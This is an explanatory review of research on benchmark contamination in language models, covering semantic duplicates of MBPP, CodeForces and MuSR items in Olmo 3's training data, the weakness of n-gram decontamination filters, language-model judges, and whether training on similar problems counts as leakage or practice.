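Correcting for similar items requires knowing which items belong together, and many benchmarks don't record this. A developer can find near-duplicates and use the connected components as groups, unless they have merged into one giant component. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, instead cluster the prompts' embeddings and treat the number of clusters as unknown. They give each cluster equal weight in the final score and assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success. On four small sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent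 items by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Surprisingly, their corrected intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. For one model and attack, the estimated success rate changed from 31% (interval 22–40%) to 26% (interval 24–28%). This is probably because their method averages over the clusters in the test and does not account for how the clusters might differ in a new test. Such intervals describe performance on this set of topics, and a developer who wants to generalize to new topics needs wider ones.

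### Variants that test consistency

Some benchmarks include near-duplicates on purpose. MGSM contains translations of the same problems to test whether a model can solve them in different languages, so deleting all but one version would make that comparison impossible.

De Silva and colleagues made a second version of a harder set of their questions, rewording them and reordering the answer options. Claude Opus 4.6 got 58.7% of the original questions and 59.9% of the reworded ones right, but it got both versions right only 48.0% of the time. Testing on either version alone would not have revealed this inconsistency. When a test includes several versions of each question, a developer can group them, report the share of groups in which the model gets every version right, and calculate the error bars with the group as the unit.

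In another set, De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in each question, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time. A deduplication program would probably treat the two versions as copies, even though the test depends on the small difference between them.

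## Olmo 3: benchmark items reworded in the training data

Two programming problems can have different stories and almost no wording in common but still need the same solution. A model trained on one may do better on the other. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in the public training data of the open language model Olmo 3. They also trained models on similar problems to see how much test scores rose.

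The study counts a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, which covers more than rewordings. One test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a training example about finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing every 0 with 1 and every 1 with −1 turns the test problem into the training example. It is debatable whether training on such an example is leakage or ordinary practice, and the interpretation of the study's figures depends on the answer.

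### Searching the training data

Olmo 3 was trained first on trillions of tokens of general text (pretraining), then on example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with answers that a program can check (post-training). Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 GB in total. This took two days on eight GPUs.

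They searched for duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python tasks for beginners) and CodeForces (programming contest problems). For each test problem, they ranked the texts in each of five training datasets by cosine similarity to the problem and kept the top 0.1%. From these, they took 100 candidates per dataset, either the closest or a random sample. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had judged to be duplicates.

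To measure the first judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognized at least 96% of the exact and reworded duplicates. But when the training example contained the test problem as a special case, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly classified at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their counts are lower bounds. This is convincing for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates, far more than a 5.5% error rate could produce, but less certain for CodeForces. Its 468 problems had 234,000 candidates, of which the search confirmed 1,150, or 0.5%. The judges would produce that many pairs if they wrongly accepted only one candidate in 200. The first judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but the sample included only 23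 such pairs.

### Duplicates of every MBPP problem

The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest match would have found a duplicate for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that checks too few matches can greatly understate the overlap. Easier contest problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

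The share of candidates that were duplicates rose with cosine similarity. It was below 1% for similarities under about 0.35, climbed quickly between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8, so 15% to 40% of even the most similar candidates were distinct problems.

Another language model sorted the confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of the MBPP pairs by how the two texts were related.

| Relation of the training example to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
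|---|---|---|
| Almost the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite question, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only a quarter of the CodeForces pairs are restatements or rewordings in the same language. The largest group consists of different problems solved by the same algorithm, as in the example of the 0s and 1s.

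Some of the matches would also be poor sources to copy from. For example, one test problem asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line C function that writes 4/3 with integers. C rounds this down to 1, so the result is a quarter too small.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage, although the developers reported a ZebraLogic score. They have since corrected the error. The model's score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase.

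### What published filters remove

Developers usually decontaminate training data by looking for word sequences it shares with benchmarks. *Olmo 3* describes a program that indexes all the sequences in the benchmarks, scans the training documents for them, and extends each match to the surrounding text. It then scores the overlap, giving rare sequences more weight. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this filter and several others to the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

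| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared strings of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared sequences of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All filters tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. The test is hard because the Olmo developers had already filtered the data for shared wording, which removed the easiest duplicates. Most of the remaining pairs are also different problems, which these filters were never meant to remove. But the filters do badly even at removing near-identical wording, since together they removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs, while 15.3% have almost the same wording.

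Many developers know about this gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open model, describes decontamination with the Olmo program and states that the program will not find paraphrased or translated items.

### Why developers kept using word sequences

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on models from the institute that develops Olmo, explains why its developers chose word sequences over embeddings. They tried both and found it hard to tell from embeddings whether two texts were paraphrases or just the same kind of text. They used sequences of eight tokens. A token in a test item counts as matched if it is in an eight-token sequence that also occurs in the training example, and the two items count as overlapping if more than half of the test item's tokens match. This rule removed 11.3% of one collection of maths problems.

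*Tulu 3* says the rule catches maths problems in which only the numbers differ, but it can do so only if long stretches of text stay the same. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother. A training problem describes Diane, who is 16, and two other people in the same way, with 30 in place of 24. Both ask for the other two people's combined age today. The longest run of words they share is "What is the sum of the ages of", which covers 8 of the 40 words in Emil's problem, or 20%. This is far below the rule's threshold of one half, so the rule would keep Diane's problem in the training data.

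### Language models as judges

Yang and colleagues proposed the method that Spiesberger and colleagues later used, in which embeddings find candidates and a language model judges them. Yang's group tested it on questions from three MMLU subjects. For each subject, they used 100 pairs of an original question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. Searching for shared ten-word sequences found none of the reworded questions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best.

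| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| English embeddings, reworded questions | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Judge, reworded questions | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| English embeddings, Chinese translations | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Judge, Chinese translations | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

The embeddings outperformed the judge in two subjects, but the test used random pairs, which made it easier than searching a real corpus. Yang and colleagues also found that no single threshold suited all subjects. A cosine threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra, where even unrelated questions resemble each other, but missed reworded questions in sociology.

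*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) tested the methods on more realistic pairs. The study searched 16 collections of maths training problems for items from six benchmarks, and two reviewers labelled 594 of the resulting candidate pairs without seeing their similarity scores. The table shows how the removal rules performed on collections and test questions the study had set aside. Recall counts only duplicates among the candidates, so it excludes any the search missed.

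| Rule | Precision | Recall | Removed from all 1.67 million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Mainly exact match or a language model's judgement | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

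On the other collections, the 0.90 rule had a precision of only 22%, compared with 95% for the judge. This supports *Tulu 3*'s complaint about embeddings, but also shows that a judge can fix the problem with little loss of training data.

The reviewers also examined 59 items that the 0.80 rule would have removed and found that 52 were distinct problems. However, Xin counts a problem with changed numbers as distinct, while *Tulu 3* counts it as contamination. Under the stricter *Tulu 3* definition, the rule would have correctly removed some of the 52.

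Some developers now combine all three methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that scores each training example by the 8- and 13-word sequences it shares with a benchmark question and by the cosine similarity of short passages. For each question, the search selects the 20 examples with the highest combined score and a few more by each separate score. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges the examples above a minimum similarity, and the developers remove those it rates as serious contamination. If a question has hundreds of duplicates, one search could miss some, so the developers would have to repeat it after each removal to find them all.

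### Training on rephrased tests

Yang and colleagues also measured how much scores rise when reworded test items stay in the training data. They trained models on whole benchmarks that a language model had rephrased, after checking that the new versions shared no long word sequences with the originals. The scores of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A related programming model's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

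Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and answer options also raised the same Llama 2 model's score, to 80.9%. Exposure in these experiments was extreme, since every test item had a reworded version in the training data and the MMLU models went through them 16 times. Because no items were held out from rewording, the experiments could not show whether the models had memorized the answers or learned to solve such problems.

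Spiesberger and colleagues separated the two by training on duplicates of only half of each benchmark and testing on both halves. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR. The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects each, and a program built every mystery from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. The researchers could make duplicates of a mystery by writing a new story from the same tree, or by also changing the facts about the innocent suspect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items, and the researchers trained Olmo 3 on these solutions.

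The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is for a benchmark from a similar field: TrueDetective for MuSR, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Training items | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR: new story, same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
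| MuSR: new story, some facts changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic: reordered, renamed and reworded | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP: reworded, with new solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the models improved as much on mysteries without duplicates as on those with them, so they must have learned something general about solving such mysteries. The worked solutions probably helped a lot, since accuracy was four to five points lower when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini generated them.

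Exact copies of MBPP tasks had the opposite effect, raising scores a lot on the copied half and hardly at all on the other, which looks like memorization. Reworded MBPP tasks raised scores on both halves and on HumanEval, although the MBPP gains were at most about twice the standard error. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised scores but reworded ones hardly did, and the most heavily altered puzzles made the model worse. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that these puzzles differed too much from the style of the test.

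The researchers also trained on the corpus texts that were closest to the test items in embedding space but were not duplicates. This changed MuSR accuracy by −0.7 or +2.6 points, depending on the dataset, raised MBPP by 2.4 points and lowered ZebraLogic by 14.0. They conclude that topical similarity cannot explain the gains from duplicates. The comparison is weak for MuSR because the highest similarity in the corpus was only about 0.4 and none of the texts was a mystery like those in MuSR.

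A better comparison would train on new mysteries that match no test item. If these also added 20 points, the gain would come from practice with this type of mystery rather than from duplication. The equal gains on the two halves suggest the experiment would show this.

### Four duplicates in 10,000

Training on duplicates alone exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them with ordinary data. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, which implies that four in 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test problem. To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 general training examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries, and trained three models on the mixture for ten epochs.

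The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in training.

| Model | Before training | General data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Models trained on semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher in accuracy than models trained on general data. Exact copies brought the Qwen models to 99% or more on the half of the mysteries that had copies in the training data, but did no better than semantic duplicates on the other half. Olmo 3's result is the least stable. The duplicates made no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap came from a decline in the model trained on general data.

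It is doubtful that MuSR duplicates occur naturally at this rate. The search found none in the corpus, and the rate comes from beginner programming tasks, which are among the most common exercises on the web. The rate seems high even for MBPP. If each of the 257 test problems had its own duplicates at this rate, the duplicates would make up 10% of the training data. The total would be lower if some training examples duplicated several test problems, but 10% is still a lot for a corpus of mostly web text. The search confirmed only two or three duplicates for each contest problem.

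Before training on the 500 mysteries, the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. The training may have taught them how to approach the task, which a stronger model would already know. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the effect could be smaller or larger at the size of today's leading models.

Spiesberger and colleagues mention further limits. Olmo 3 scores near chance on TrueDetective, so that benchmark could hardly reveal a small improvement in reasoning, and ARC-Challenge contains no logic puzzles. The model had also trained on duplicates of MBPP and copies of ZebraLogic before the experiments began, so its "unseen" items were not really new to it. Companies now reword text to make more training data, so the training data of closed models may contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's. The researchers warn against using their results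 to debunk language models. They consider the benchmark gains real but confounded, meaning that the scores mix broader ability with practice on similar items.

### When practice cannot help

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses tasks on which practice is useless, so any gain must come from leaked information. Each of the 2,048 tasks is a small database query or Python function with one value missing and four values to choose from. The task includes an arbitrary key, and a private list assigns one of the four values to that key. Nothing in the task reveals the right value, so a model that hasn't seen the list has a 25% chance of guessing it.

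Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the list entries for a different half of the tasks. The effect of exposure is the difference in score on each task between the version trained on its entry and the version that wasn't. This controls for the possibility that leaked items are easier. For Mistral 7B, exposure added 3.2 points on database queries and 7.2 on Python functions. For Gemma 4 31B, it added 10.7 and 4.3 points, respectively. Accuracy on unexposed tasks stayed at about 25%, as expected.

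The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Each entry appeared 64 times in training, in two formats, but in the test Singh applied the trained weights at only 28% to 44% of full strength. The figures therefore can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks.

The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when the data fields had new names (2.8 to 5.6 points). However, every version kept the same key, which the model could still use to recall the value. Reworded exam questions usually don't contain a fixed key like this.

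### Leakage or practice

Emil's and Diane's problems have different answers, 50 and 47, so a model cannot solve one by remembering the answer to the other. It has to repeat the steps with new numbers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether training on such a problem is contamination. Diane's problem is a semantic duplicate by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, because anyone who can solve it can solve Emil's.

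The argument for treating this as practice is that people learn the same way. A student who learns to find the largest sum in a list, and then recognizes the same task in a problem about 0s and 1s, has understood something. If every example of the algorithm were deleted from the training data, MBPP would test whether a model can invent it, which is much harder than what the benchmark was meant to measure. Many users also ask for beginner tasks such as computing the volume of a sphere. A model trained without examples of these tasks would be less useful, and its score would understate what a normally trained model can do for those users. The score on the half of MuSR without duplicates is a fair estimate of how well the model solves new mysteries generated by the same program.

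The argument for calling it leakage is that hardly anyone needs a model to solve mysteries from that program. People read a MuSR score as a sign of general reasoning ability, which works only if the mysteries are about as unfamiliar to the model as the other problems it will face. Training on 125 of them added 20 points without any clear gain on TrueDetective. If only one of two developers has such mysteries in its data, the difference in scores may reflect the data more than the models' ability to reason. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, describe such a score as measuring exam-oriented competence rather than understanding that carries over to new tasks.

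Test-like material is also more common in training data than in ordinary use. *K2-Horizon* lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way test items get into training data. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) found that the filters developers use to select high-quality web pages tend to rate leaked benchmark questions very highly.

Godey and colleagues also deliberately trained French-English models on mixes with up to 75% benchmark test data. The models became competitive with others of their size, even on benchmarks left out of the mix, but the quality of their writing fell moderately. Training on some benchmarks apparently improved results on others, though the drop in writing quality suggests that this was partly skill at benchmarks rather than a general improvement.

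The origin of a training example settles some of these cases. If someone made it by rewording, translating or renumbering a test item, it depends on that item and belongs on the same side of a split. If someone wrote it independently and it only needs the same algorithm, it is reasonable to treat it as practice, because it would exist even without the benchmark. But training datasets seldom include the origin of each problem. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval tasks in a dataset that an OpenAI model had generated, and nobody can tell whether the model had memorized the tasks or produced similar ones independently.

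Other cases depend on how the score will be used. To claim that a model can write simple Python functions, a developer needs to remove reworded test items from the training data but can keep exercises that use the same algorithms. To claim that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems, the developer needs a kind of test that is absent from the training data, and removing individual duplicates will not provide one.

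Developers who split their own collections face the same choice when they decide what counts as a link. If they link all problems that share an algorithm, they could easily produce a giant component, because one contest problem often combines several algorithms. Linking only reworded or renumbered versions of a problem keeps the groups small, and the test then measures performance on new problems that may need familiar methods.

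Yang and colleagues recommend exams that developers use only once, such as the latest programming contests, so that copies of the questions can't reach the training data beforehand. But models will still have been trained on thousands of earlier contest problems, so even a new contest mostly tests a familiar kind of task.
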